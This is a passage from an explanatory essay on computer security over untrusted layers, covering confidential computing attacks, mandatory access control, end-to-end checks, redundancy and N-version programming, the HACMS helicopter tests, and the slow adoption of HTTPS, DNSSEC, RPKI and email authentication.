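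Ports and Garfinkel proposed checking the operating system's results, because checking a result is often simpler than producing it. To check the lock, the program can keep a protected flag that shows whether any task already holds it. Checkoway and Shacham reply that memory management is harder to check, because a checker might need to account for almost everything the kernel does to manage memory. They also note that libraries make system calls, so even a careful application developer may not know which results the program depends on. They conclude that software meant to run safely on a hostile operating system will need to be designed for it.

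### Protected hardware

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) moved the protection into the processor. SGX lets a program create an enclave, a region of memory that the processor encrypts and closes to all other software, including the operating system. SGX alone does not stop Iago attacks, because the enclave still depends on the operating system for services.

*Shielding applications from an untrusted cloud with Haven* (Baumann, Peinado and Hunt, 2014) presented a solution that put most of an operating system, a modified version of Windows 8, inside the enclave with the application. The application's requests therefore went mainly to code that the application's owner had chosen. Only a small set of basic requests, such as those for memory and file storage, went outside the enclave, and Haven checked the answers. Haven ran unmodified copies of Apache and the database SQL Server, though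 on Intel's emulator because the chips were not ready.

Haven was designed to protect secrecy and integrity but not availability, because the host can always refuse to run the program. Its protection depended on Intel having built the processor correctly. It did not cover side channels, which are clues such as timing that reveal what a program is doing without showing its data.

Cloud companies now offer a broader version of this protection, the confidential virtual machine, which shields a whole rented machine, including its operating system. AMD's technology for this is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. Customers check such a machine through attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of the software it started. Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 broke these protections at several levels.

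Like the Iago attacks, the attack in *BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) uses an old interface. Firmware uses this interface, ACPI, to describe a computer's hardware to the operating system, and the description can include small programs that the operating system runs. On a rented machine the cloud host supplies the description, so a malicious host could use it to put code into the customer's kernel, under both Linux and Windows, without affecting attestation. The researchers built a defence that limits which memory these programs can reach, and Privasys, in *ACPI* (2026), proposed a Linux patch with a similar aim.

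Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, attacked the connections inside AMD's chips. AMD lets the motherboard's startup firmware set some of the routes that data takes, even though its threat model treats that firmware as untrusted. The researchers changed the routes so that certain writes from the chip's security processor never reached memory. Those writes should have set up the table that protects each virtual machine's memory from the host. Without them, the host could read and change the customer's data and forge attestation reports.

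*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack on the secret from which an AMD chip derives its signing keys. AMD designed the keys so that someone who breaks old firmware cannot pretend to be running a newer version. Shen and Qin took control of old firmware on EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. AMD had stopped software from reading the fuses that store the secret, but had not properly stopped it from writing to them. Shen and Qin used this flaw to recover the secret and forge reports for any firmware version, so a customer could no longer rely on a report that the machine was up to date.

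Other attacks used methods that manufacturers had excluded from their threat models. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered what people typed to AI models running under Intel TDX. Before a model processes text, a program looks up each word or part of a word in a table to get a number for it. The researchers, acting as a malicious host, worked out the words by watching which parts of the table the program accessed. They did not need physical access to the machine or decrypt its memory.

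The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) required physical access. For less than $1,000, the researchers built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory. An earlier estimate had put the cost at about $170,000. They used the device to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and signing keys from a protected AMD machine. Intel and AMD regard such attacks as out of scope because servers normally stand in guarded data centres. Some blockchain networks, however, let anyone join with a machine kept anywhere, provided that it passes attestation, so that assumption never held for them.

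Customers may still be better off with these protections, since an ordinary cloud host can read a customer's memory without attacking anything. But they must now trust a complicated chip, much of whose design is secret, instead of the host's software. Companies can sometimes repair the chip's firmware, but Intel has indicated that no update can fix the memory encryption that Chuang and colleagues exploited.

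### Mandatory access control since 1998

Loscocco and colleagues wrote that no operating system with mandatory security had become mainstream, partly because the existing ones supported only a fixed kind of policy. This has since changed. In 2000, the NSA released Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), which lets administrators write their own policies, and Linux's developers included it in the standard kernel in 2003. Android has enforced SELinux rules throughout the system since 2014. Android and iPhones both run each app in a sandbox, which limits the app to its own files and whatever else the system allows.

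These measures fixed much of the problem. Even a malicious game on a phone normally cannot open the banking app's files. On the clinic's server, a suitable SELinux policy could stop the infected attachment from reading the database or editing the staff table. But someone has to write that policy, because the standard one on common Linux distributions mainly confines network services and leaves programs that users start themselves largely unrestricted.

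SELinux also runs inside the Linux kernel, which consists of millions of lines of code, mostly in C. An attacker who gains control of the kernel through a flaw elsewhere in it can switch off SELinux's checks. Adding mandatory controls to a large kernel did not provide the assurance that the 1998 paper had called the "ultimate missing link". Trusted paths are still uncommon, so a malicious app can imitate a bank's login page. The appointment program cannot do its job without the patients' notes, so no access policy can keep it away from them, and a flaw in the program can still expose them.

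## How software can be secure on top of a layer it does not trust

Premise 2 covers only the layers that software must trust, and designers can partly choose which layers those are. The clinic already encrypts its traffic, which keeps its patients' notes secret from the routers that carry them, so not everything built on an insecure layer is insecure.

### Checking at the ends

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) discusses which parts of a system should handle jobs such as error checking and encryption. Its main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. A's disk may return damaged data, the software on either computer may copy it wrongly, a processor or memory chip may have a brief fault, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either computer may crash partway through. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one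 of these dangers.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" recommends one check that covers the whole transfer of a file from computer A to computer B. A stores the file with a checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents. After the transfer, B reads its new copy back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. If it matches the stored checksum, the transfer is complete, and otherwise the program tries again. The program does not need to identify which part failed. The end-to-end argument is that if only the application can do a job completely, the application must still do it even when a lower layer does it too.

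Saltzer and colleagues had seen programmers at MIT rely on a network that verified a checksum each time a packet travelled from one gateway to the next. The programmers assumed that their data was safe, but no checksum protected it inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it damaged many of an operating system's source files. The owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printed listings.

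Checks in lower layers can still save time. If a network loses one message in 100, a file of 100 messages arrives complete with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a file of 1,000 messages, the probability is about 1 in 23,000, so a program that could only resend the whole file would almost never finish. It therefore makes sense for a lower layer to replace lost messages, even though the final check is still needed to confirm that the copy is right.

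The same paper gives three reasons to encrypt in the application. If the network does the encrypting, the application has to trust it with the keys. The data is also unprotected from when the network decrypts it until it reaches the application. And the application still has to check who sent the message.

An ordinary checksum does not protect against attackers, because someone who alters a file can calculate a matching checksum. The two ends need a checksum that depends on a secret key. If the clinic's program also encrypts the notes and can reliably identify the other end, it can detect any change that a router makes, and the router cannot read the notes.

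Availability is among the things that remain exposed, since a router can drop every message. Clark and Blumenthal note in *The end-to-end argument and application design* that encryption at the ends cannot prevent attacks that flood a network with traffic, and that only measures inside the network can stop them.

Whoever controls a router can also see traffic patterns, including the destination the router needs to forward each packet, the packet's size, and when it passes. If a patient's former partner controls the home router, the partner can learn that the patient contacted a clinic, which for some clinics is a serious disclosure by itself. The partner might also guess from the pattern that the patient made a booking.

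The largest gap is at the endpoints. Clark and Blumenthal point out that the original end-to-end argument assumed both ends worked properly and trusted each other. In their example, a user in St. Louis moves a file from a computer in San Francisco to one in Boston and compares the checksums the two report. If the Boston computer is malicious, it can damage the file and still report the checksum of the correct version.

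Clark and Blumenthal suggest speaking of "trust-to-trust" instead of "end-to-end". A function belongs wherever the people who depend on it can trust something to perform it, which is often but not always at the ends. For example, a virus filter may be better placed at a mail provider than on a home computer, which the virus could infect before the filter examines it.

In another reported case, a volunteer in Africa had to use a mail server that kept losing messages. The volunteer and their correspondents numbered their emails in the subject line and acknowledged the numbers in their replies, so they could notice a loss without repairing the server.

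### Small trusted units between untrusted machines

End-to-end encryption does not protect a secret if the computer at one end is programmed to leak it. *A Distributed Secure System* (Rushby and Randell, 1983) presents a design for military offices in which ordinary Unix machines do most of the computing but don't have to be trusted to keep documents of different secrecy levels apart. A machine might even contain a hidden program that cooperates with a spy tapping the office network.

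The design assigns each machine a single security level, so it does not rely on security inside the machine. For example, one machine handles only Secret documents, and all its users have at least a Secret clearance. A small trusted unit between each machine and the network lets the machine exchange messages only with machines at its own level. The network must be the machines' only means of communicating. The units encrypt each message with that level's key and add a checksum, so that nobody can splice an Unclassified label onto a Secret message.

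The encryption has to stop a hidden program on the sending machine from signalling to a wiretapper, as well as stop the wiretapper from reading messages. Suppose the program is written to send the bits 01101, and the encryption unit encrypts each block of data separately. The program can use one block, X, for 0 and another, Y, for 1, and send them in the order XYYXY. The unit might turn this into PQQPQ, and the wiretapper can read the pattern without breaking the cipher. Rushby and Randell prevent this by using a form of encryption in which each block affects the next, and by starting every message with a different random block.

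The program could still send signals by varying the length, timing or destination of its messages. The units therefore pad everything into pieces of equal size and exchange dummy messages. This slows such leaks but does not stop them completely.

People at the Top Secret level also need to read Secret documents. The design provides a shared file store, where a Secret user publishes a file and a Top Secret user can fetch a copy. Sending files directly up the network would be unsafe, because the sender needs confirmation that a file arrived, and the confirmation could carry a Top Secret message down.

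The store keeps its files on another untrusted Unix machine, which is in the same position as the filing clerk in Rushby's imaginary bureaucracy. A corrupt Top Secret machine can spell ENIGMA to it by requesting files in a certain order. The design allows the word to reach the storage machine but makes it very hard for the word to get out again:

- A trusted file manager adds a keyed checksum to each file before storing it, and verifies the checksum when the file comes back. The storage machine therefore cannot hide a message in the file.
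- The checksum also covers the file's name, so the storage machine cannot signal by returning a different file from the one requested.
- Each file has a time stamp, and the manager remembers the stamps of files used in roughly the last five minutes. The storage machine can still signal by returning older versions, but only very slowly.

With these few simple checks, secrecy no longer depends on any part of the Unix system. The Unix software needs no changes and runs at full speed, whereas Rushby and Randell say that general-purpose systems built on security kernels ran three to ten times slower than their insecure counterparts. They expected each unit to fit on one circuit board and cost less than $1,000. They accepted that the units could not stop an attacker from destroying messages or flooding the network.

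The design did badly in practice at first. Rushby recounts in *An Appreciation of Some of Brian Randell's Contributions To Computer Security* that Britain's defence research establishment spent about a decade on prototypes and arranged trials at three sites in 1994. At one site, the first attempt failed because the government had supplied faulty keys. After the second attempt, the testers judged the system too slow and unreliable for regular use. At another site, the units missed packets containing keys when the network was busy. The Treasury then abandoned its own trial.

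Rushby calls this "a disappointing failure", though the problems he lists concern speed and reliability, not leaked secrets. He and Randell blame the technology of the time and British management practices, and he acknowledges that they would naturally think so. American defence engineers later revived the approach under the name MILS, and Rushby lists the F-22 and F-35 fighter aircraft among the systems that use it.

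### Redundancy

In *Building Reliable Secure Computing Systems out of Unreliable Insecure Components*, Dobson and Randell (1986) discussed the limitations of the trusted computing base and suggested designing highly secure systems with the techniques of fault tolerance. A fault-tolerant system keeps working when some of its parts fail, whereas every part of a trusted computing base must, by definition, behave correctly.

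The simplest such technique is a majority vote. Suppose three copies of a program each give a wrong answer with probability 0.1, independently of one another, and the system uses the answer that at least two of them give. In the worst case, in which wrong answers always agree, the system fails if two or three copies fail:

- The probability that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027.
- The probability that all three fail is 0.1³ = 0.001.

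The total is 0.028, so three unreliable copies make a system that fails less than a third as often as one copy. If each copy fails with probability p, the system fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is lower than p whenever p is below one half.

Voting among three copies of a program depends on the copies failing independently. That is plausible for a burnt-out chip but not for an attack, because, as Schneider points out, an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the others. If the copies are identical and an attacker has a 0.1 chance of knowing a flaw in the program, the chance of defeating all three is also 0.1, so the vote adds no protection.

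Copying weakens secrecy, because the attacker needs to break into only one copy. If there are three copies and each leaks independently with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Secret sharing avoids that problem. The clinic could divide the key to its records among three servers so that any two can reconstruct it but one alone learns nothing. One method treats the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and gives each server a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, but lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use a special arithmetic to make this exact. An attacker now has to break into two servers, so if failures are independent, the chance of losing the key is 0.028 again. But the servers must not share a flaw, and whichever computer reconstructs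 the key to use it has to be trusted.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that the value of redundancy depends on the attack. It discusses the 13 root name servers on which the internet's DNS depends. Fires and floods will rarely disable all of them at once. If each server has its own well-chosen password, guessing all the passwords takes 13 times as much work as guessing one. If all 13 run software with the same back door, attacking them all takes little more work than attacking one. And if an attacker can corrupt the whole system by quietly altering one server, adding servers only adds targets.

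An obvious remedy is to have different people write the copies. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately also fail independently, and reported the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple missile-defence system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random cases.

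Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in some cases as many as eight failed together. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), two or more programs failed in 1,255 cases, while independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, even when they work alone.

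AI systems seem to do this too. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents from five vendors write 69 programs from the same specification, a third of them in each of three languages. Shape of Code compares the numbers of shared failures:

| Programs | Expected if independent | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
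| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but they still failed together far more often than they would by chance. The number of shared failures was almost the same in every language, so these mistakes probably came from how the agents understood the problem. Writing a second version in another language may do little to prevent such mistakes, though it can remove others, such as C's buffer overflows.

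Diversity can help without complete independence. Littlewood and Strigini report that systems combining several versions were on average much more reliable than single versions. They also give a formula for how much two different defences gain from being combined. If defence A misses a random attack with probability Q_A, and B misses one with probability Q_B, then

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance.

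The covariance measures how much the two defences tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose there are two equally common types of attack, and A misses 20% of the first type and none of the second, so that Q_A is 0.1. If B has the same weakness, both miss 4% of the first type, which is 2% of all attacks, twice the 1% that independence would give. If B instead misses 20% of the second type and none of the first, no attack gets past both. A good pair of defences therefore has different weaknesses, and may not be the two that score best separately.

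These averages hold only if the attacks arrive in a fixed mixture. An attacker who learns that both defences are weak against the first type will use only that type and get past both 4% of the time instead of 2%. Knight and Leveson's million test cases were also random, whereas an attacker would look for the input on which eight programs fail.

### A verified layer underneath

Separate machines are expensive, and a helicopter has little room for them. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, had already proposed designing a secure system as if its parts were separate machines joined by a few wires. A small program called a separation kernel can run all the parts on one processor while keeping them as isolated as they would be on separate machines.

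*From DSS to MILS* (Rushby, 2011) explains that this splits security into the problem of deciding which information may flow where and the problem of stopping parts that share a processor or disk from leaking information to each other. Its simplest example has a store of sensitive documents, a network, and a trusted release agent that removes whatever must stay secret. The store connects to the agent, and the agent connects to the network. The most important feature is that the store has no direct connection to the network. The store can be old and full of flaws, provided that the kernel never allows a direct connection and the agent works correctly.

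DARPA tried this approach on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. The aircraft included a small quadcopter drone and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA hired a red team, professional attackers who test a system for its owner. In 2013 the red team broke into the helicopter's original software and could have crashed the helicopter or flown it wherever they liked.

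The engineers then changed the helicopter's mission computer in stages. They put the existing Linux system in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, running on seL4. The developers of this small kernel had proved mathematically that its code meets its specification. The engineers moved the camera software, which the helicopter did not need for flight, into another virtual machine. They later moved some critical functions out of Linux to run directly on the kernel.

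For the next test, the red team started with full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine. In six weeks they could not break out of it or disrupt the flight software. In February 2017 the helicopter flew over Arizona while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks took over some subsystems but did not endanger the flight.

The red team also spent six weeks on the quadcopter, with access to its source code, and found no way in. But the engineers had written much of its flight software from scratch in a language that prevents memory errors, so the helicopter is better evidence about old code.

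The red team's failure is only limited evidence, because a government with a strong interest in the aircraft could spend longer than six weeks attacking it. The proof is better evidence because it covers every input to the kernel, not only those the red team tried. It still assumes that the processor works as documented and that the engineers set up the right connections. It does not cover false information that arrives by a permitted route, such as a forged satellite navigation signal.

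HACMS is consistent with premise 2, because the flight software still depends on the layer beneath it, which is now trustworthy. It is stronger evidence against the strict version of premise 4, which holds that nobody can make up for a missing security design afterwards. The engineers kept most of the old software and greatly improved overall security. The Linux system was no more secure than before, but a break-in there could do less damage.

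### Confinement works in the other direction

The camera's virtual machine and the app sandboxes on phones are examples of confinement, which means running an untrusted part so that it can access only what it has been given. Confinement protects the lower layer, and the other programs that use it, from the confined part, but it does not protect the confined part from the lower layer.

The clinic could confine its new tool server so that the server can read the list of free slots but not the doctor's notes. If an attacker takes over the server, the notes are still safe, so the clinic can remove the server from the trusted computing base for the notes. But the operating system can still read everything the server handles. If the clinic rents its machine from a cloud company, the company's confinement protects the company and its other customers from the clinic. The clinic needs different measures,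 such as the protected hardware that Intel and AMD sell, to keep its data from the company.

Sandboxing may therefore be a good reason to run a program, but it does not show whether it is safe to give that program a secret.

### When a layer can be left untrusted

Taken together, these methods suggest that software can do without trusting a layer, for a given security property, if five conditions hold:

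1. The property does not require the layer to keep working, or something else can take over when it stops. Secrecy and integrity often meet this condition. Availability meets it only if there is an alternative, such as a second network.
2. The software can detect every wrong answer that would break the property. This is easy for a file with a keyed checksum and much harder for an operating system's memory management, which is why Iago attacks work.
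3. The layer cannot reach the code, memory and keys that do the checking.
4. What the layer can observe, including addresses, sizes and timing, does not reveal the secret, or reveals it too slowly to matter.
5. If protection depends on several parts, no single attack can defeat enough of them to break the property.

Meeting these conditions can shrink the trusted computing base but not eliminate it, because something has to do the checking. Clark and Blumenthal write that if no part of a system is reliable, being careful is extremely complex and costly, or essentially impossible. The routers between the clinic and its patients meet all the conditions for keeping the notes secret, as long as the clinic doesn't also need to hide that a patient contacted it. The clinic's operating system fails the third condition because it controls the memory in which the appointment program would run its checks.

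## Why insecure protocols are hard to replace

When software has to trust a layer, the only remedies are to replace or repair it. Premise 3 holds that replacing it costs more than anyone will pay. Network protocols are a good test of this premise because engineers specified safer versions of the main ones years ago, and researchers measure their use. Browsers now load nearly all web pages over encrypted connections, but nobody outside laboratories uses a 2017 standard for signing every step of an internet route.

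### Incentives and insecure products

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as bad technology does. One of his examples is cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer. Proving the bank wrong was almost impossible, so banks in those countries grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

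Insecure software products are also hard to replace. A product is worth more to each customer when more people use it, and leaving it is expensive, so the company that gets ahead early tends to win. To get ahead, it has to attract developers who write programs for its product, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson therefore considered the motto "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" rational in many such markets. But by version 3, customers have bought programs and trained staff, and many of those programs may rely on the old, insecure behaviour.

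Insecure protocols are also hard to replace because much of the benefit of security goes to other people. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's remark that computer users might pay $100 for software that protects them from attack, but would hardly pay $1 to stop their machines being used to attack Amazon.

### A small model of lock-in

Lock-in is the state in which a technology stays in use because leaving it costs each user more than that user gains. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, modelled how it affects security. In a simplified version of their model, a user adopts the secure version of a protocol if

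a + b·x > c,

where a is the benefit the user gets alone, x is the share of other users who have adopted, b is the extra benefit if all of them have, and c is the cost.

Suppose 1,000 clinics send each other referral letters over an insecure protocol. The secure version costs each clinic $50 a year. It is worth $20 a year to a clinic that adopts it alone, perhaps because it protects letters between the clinic's own branches, and up to $100 more as other clinics adopt it. If all of them switched, each would gain $20 + $100 − $50 = $70 a year, for a total of $70,000. But a clinic that switched alone would lose $30 a year, so no clinic switches first.

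The tipping point is where 20 + 100x = 50, which gives x = 30%. A clinic loses by switching until 30% of clinics have switched, after which every remaining clinic gains by doing so. Ozment and Schechter prefer a benefit curve that rises quickly and then flattens, which lowers the tipping point but does not remove it.

They discuss several ways to get past it, which would work like this for the clinics:

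- A regulator fines every clinic that does not adopt. Any fine above $30 is enough.
- A regulator compels only some clinics. Once slightly more than 300 have adopted, the rest follow voluntarily.
- A supplier bundles the secure version with something else that is worth more than $30 to a lone clinic.
- A government pays for free software that brings the cost below $20.
- A hospital chain with more than 300 clinics adopts for its own sake, or a group of that size agrees to switch together.

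SSH, a secure protocol for controlling a computer remotely, spread partly because it met the internal needs of large organisations. People mostly use it to reach their own employer's machines, so a company got nearly the full benefit of switching even if no other company did.

Adoption can also start and then stall. Suppose 100 of the clinics treat celebrities, so the secure version is worth $60 to each of them even if nobody else has it. Those clinics adopt it, but the benefit to each of the others is now 20 + 100 × 0.1 = $30, still less than the cost. Adoption stays at 10%, although everyone would gain if the secure version spread.

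### Backward compatibility and downgrade attacks

Since users switch at different times, a new version of a protocol usually has to work with the old one. This backward compatibility makes switching easier but lets attackers keep exploiting the old version's weaknesses. Ozment and Schechter's example is an unsigned email to Bob that appears to come from Alice. If Alice signs all her mail, the message is a forgery and Bob should reject it, but if she has never adopted signatures, it may be genuine. Unless Bob knows whether Alice signs her mail, he must either accept unsigned mail and lose most of the benefit of signatures, or reject it and stop receiving mail from everyone who has not adopted them.

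Rejecting everything unsigned raises the tipping point. If a clinic that does so loses up to $100 a year in missed letters, in proportion to the clinics that have not adopted, it gains only when

20 + 100x > 50 + 100(1 − x),

which requires x to be above 65% instead of 30%.

In practice, most systems go on accepting the old version, which allows downgrade attacks. In a downgrade attack, the attacker makes two parties use an insecure version although both support a secure one. On the web it can work as follows:

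1. A patient in a café types the clinic's web name, and the browser sends an unencrypted request.
2. The clinic's server would normally reply by redirecting the browser to the encrypted version of the site, but an attacker on the café's network intercepts the request.
3. The attacker opens an encrypted connection to the clinic and passes its pages to the patient unencrypted.
4. The patient sees the real booking page, while the attacker reads and can change everything on it.

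In 2006 almost all websites that offered encryption relied on this kind of redirect, and users had to notice whether encryption was on, which most could not do reliably.

The remedy is a trustworthy way to find out who has adopted the secure protocol. SSH programs keep a record of the servers they have identified before, and since 2012 websites have been able to require browsers to use only encrypted connections in future. Both methods can leave the first connection exposed. A signed public directory of adopters would protect that connection too, and Ozment and Schechter hoped that a secure domain name system would provide one.

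### The web: HTTPS

HTTP, the web's original protocol, sends pages unencrypted and gives the browser no way to check which server it has reached. HTTPS, which the browser company Netscape introduced in the mid-1990s, adds both protections. The server sends a certificate, in which a certification authority confirms that a public key belongs to a particular domain name. The browser verifies the certificate, makes the server prove it holds the matching private key, and agrees with it on a secret key for encrypting the rest of the connection.

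In the first decade of HTTPS, Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use it, but few other sites adopted it. Ozment and Schechter reported that a certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and that the encryption used a lot of computing power. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 web server certificates, while .com alone had 40 million domain names.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for about 30–45% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, after which growth largely stopped. In 2025, excluding private addresses such as those of home routers, the share was nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows, and over 99% on Android and Mac. These figures count visits by Chrome users, so popular sites count for far more, and the share of all websites that use HTTPS could be lower.

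Two changes probably account for much of the growth in HTTPS. In 2015 the non-profit Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates, with software that installs and renews them automatically, so the cost to a typical site fell close to zero. Browser makers also put pressure on sites that hadn't switched. Since 2018 Chrome has labelled every HTTP page "Not Secure", which can put off a business's customers. The two changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

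The label was a weak defence against downgrade attacks. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) points out that the label appears only after the browser has connected and exposed the user's data, and never during a brief redirect. In October 2026 Chrome therefore began to ask all users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. Early data in Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) suggest that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week.

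Google also had to wait until encryption was more common before introducing the rule. In 2015, more than half of page loads were still unencrypted, so the rule would have produced far more warnings, and many users might have turned it off or changed browsers. The rule still exempts private addresses, because many networks use the same ones and no authority can certify who owns them.

### Domain names: DNSSEC

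A computer that asks DNS for the clinic's address cannot reliably tell a genuine answer from a forged one. DNSSEC adds signatures. A resolver, the program that looks up names, has a built-in public key for the root of the system. The root signs the key of .com, .com signs the key of the clinic's domain, and the clinic's key signs the address. Each level also records whether the level below uses signatures, so an attacker cannot simply remove them. Engineers published the first version in the late 1990s and the present one in 2005.

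In 2025, DNSSEC validation reached 36% and secure delegation 7%, according to *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) from APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. CircleID explains that validation is the share of users' queries that pass through a resolver that checks signatures, and the internet provider usually determines whether they do. Secure delegation is the share of domains whose owners have set up signatures that resolvers can check.

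No one benefits unless both sides take part in the same lookup. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports that in September 2026 about 10% of queries to 1.1.1.1, a large public resolver run by Cloudflare, were for signed domains, but only 0.54% ended in an answer validated all the way to the user's side.

Ozment and Schechter compared domain owners and internet providers to owners of video recorders and video rental shops, each of which needs the other to exist first. A domain owner who signs DNS records gains little while few resolvers check the signatures, and an internet provider that checks them gains little while few domains are signed. HTTPS reduces the benefit further. A forged DNS answer can send a patient to an attacker's server, but if that server has no valid certificate for the clinic's name, the browser warns the patient.

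If a domain owner makes a mistake with the signing keys, the domain goes offline for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. Setting up and changing keys still often takes several manual steps at different companies, as getting a certificate did before Let's Encrypt. Several national registries, including those for .ch, .cz and .se, have automated the work. The registry for .com, which holds 42% of the world's domains, cannot do so until ICANN, which coordinates domain names, approves it.

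Financial incentives seem to help adoption. APNIC Labs reported in 2023 that about 60% of domains under the Dutch .nl had DNSSEC, compared with 4.3% under .com. The high .nl rate was apparently due to incentives that included payments.

In 2006 Ozment and Schechter expected that a US government mandate for its own agencies, subsidised software and bundled services would together make DNSSEC widespread among those who would benefit, though they did not know how soon. Twenty years later, that forecast looks too hopeful. One can reconcile their model with this outcome by assuming that the benefits were smaller or the costs higher than they supposed. But hardly anyone can measure those benefits and costs in advance, so the model is better at explaining why a protocol spread than at predicting whether one will.

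### Internet routes: RPKI and BGPsec

The internet consists of more than 75,000 separately run networks. They find routes to one another with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), in which each network tells its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach and through which other networks. BGP itself doesn't require proof of these claims, so a network can announce the addresses of the clinic's hosting company, by mistake or on purpose, and receive traffic meant for the clinic.

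The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), specified in 2012, lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a record of which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject an announcement that contradicts a record, but they normally still accept one for which no record exists.

APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 60.3% of announced routes for IPv4, the older kind of internet address, matched a signed record, 2.0% contradicted one, and 37.7% had none. But only 26.6% of APNIC's test points were on networks that support filtering, the rejection of routes that contradict a record. Operators sign first because it takes little effort and carries little risk, and they put off filtering because a mistake could cut off legitimate traffic.

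A central body can quickly sign records for a whole country's routes. According to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*, China's national registry raised the share of the country's routes with signed records from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026. But signing carries some risk. A mistake in North Korea's rollout, which covered only four blocks of addresses, disconnected the country from the internet.

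Filtering out false route announcements depends on the largest networks. In an experiment described in *RoVista+* (Chung, 2026), researchers announced a block of their own addresses, then gave selected verification servers a record that made the announcement look false. A network that could reach the addresses before but not afterwards was either filtering or getting its routes from a network that was. Of the 21,827 networks tested, 2,942 (13%) were protected, but only 1,127 (5%) filtered for themselves. At the US provider Comcast, 94 networks lost contact with the addresses at the same moment because Comcast was filtering for them.

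These percentages understate RPKI's protection. Kentik finds that false routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many major networks reject them. The small model treats all users alike, but RPKI's protection depends more on which networks adopt it than on how many do.

RPKI checks only which network a route starts from, so an attacker can pass the check by claiming to be next to the rightful network and naming it as the origin. BGPsec, standardised in 2017, was meant to close this gap. Every network on the path signs the address block, the name of the next network and all the signatures before its own, so nobody can invent or remove a step.

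APNIC's *BGPsec* (2025) reports that the protocol had no production deployment by May 2025 and that no known hardware router supported it. In tests of five experimental software routers, a message from one crashed another. Signing also requires more processing and memory, but the lack of benefit for early adopters may be the greater obstacle. If each of the four networks on a route has adopted BGPsec independently with probability x, all four sign with probability x⁴, so 50% adoption protects only about 6% of such routes. With the clinics' numbers, the condition becomes 20 + 100x⁴ > 50, and the tipping point rises from 30% to 74%.

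Engineers are now trying a lighter check, ASPA, in which a network publishes a list of the providers that carry its traffic. Other networks can use the list to reject implausible paths without every router having to sign anything. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found that about 0.5% of networks had published such a list at the start of 2026.

Operators still cannot refuse routes that have no signed record. James Bensley estimated on the mailing list of the network operators' group NANOG (2026) that refusing them was years away, because more than 95% of address blocks would need records first.

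### Email: SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Email's transfer protocol, SMTP, lets a sender put any address in the "From" line. A criminal can therefore write to patients in the clinic's name. Three additions address this, as Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, explain:

- SPF, first standardised in 2006, lets the clinic publish a list in the DNS of the servers that may send its mail. It checks an address that mail servers exchange between themselves, not the one the reader sees.
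- DKIM, from 2007, adds a signature to each message. If the signature is missing, the receiving server cannot tell whether the message is forged or the clinic doesn't sign its mail.
- DMARC, from 2015, lets the clinic publish instructions for mail that fails these checks: deliver it anyway, treat it as spam, or reject it. It also requires the domain in the visible "From" line to match the one that passed the check.

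DMARC lets Bob look up what to do with an unsigned message from Alice. But the instructions are in the DNS, where most domains don't sign their records, so someone who can forge DNS answers may be able to hide them. DMARC is still useful because most email criminals have no access to the victim's network connection.

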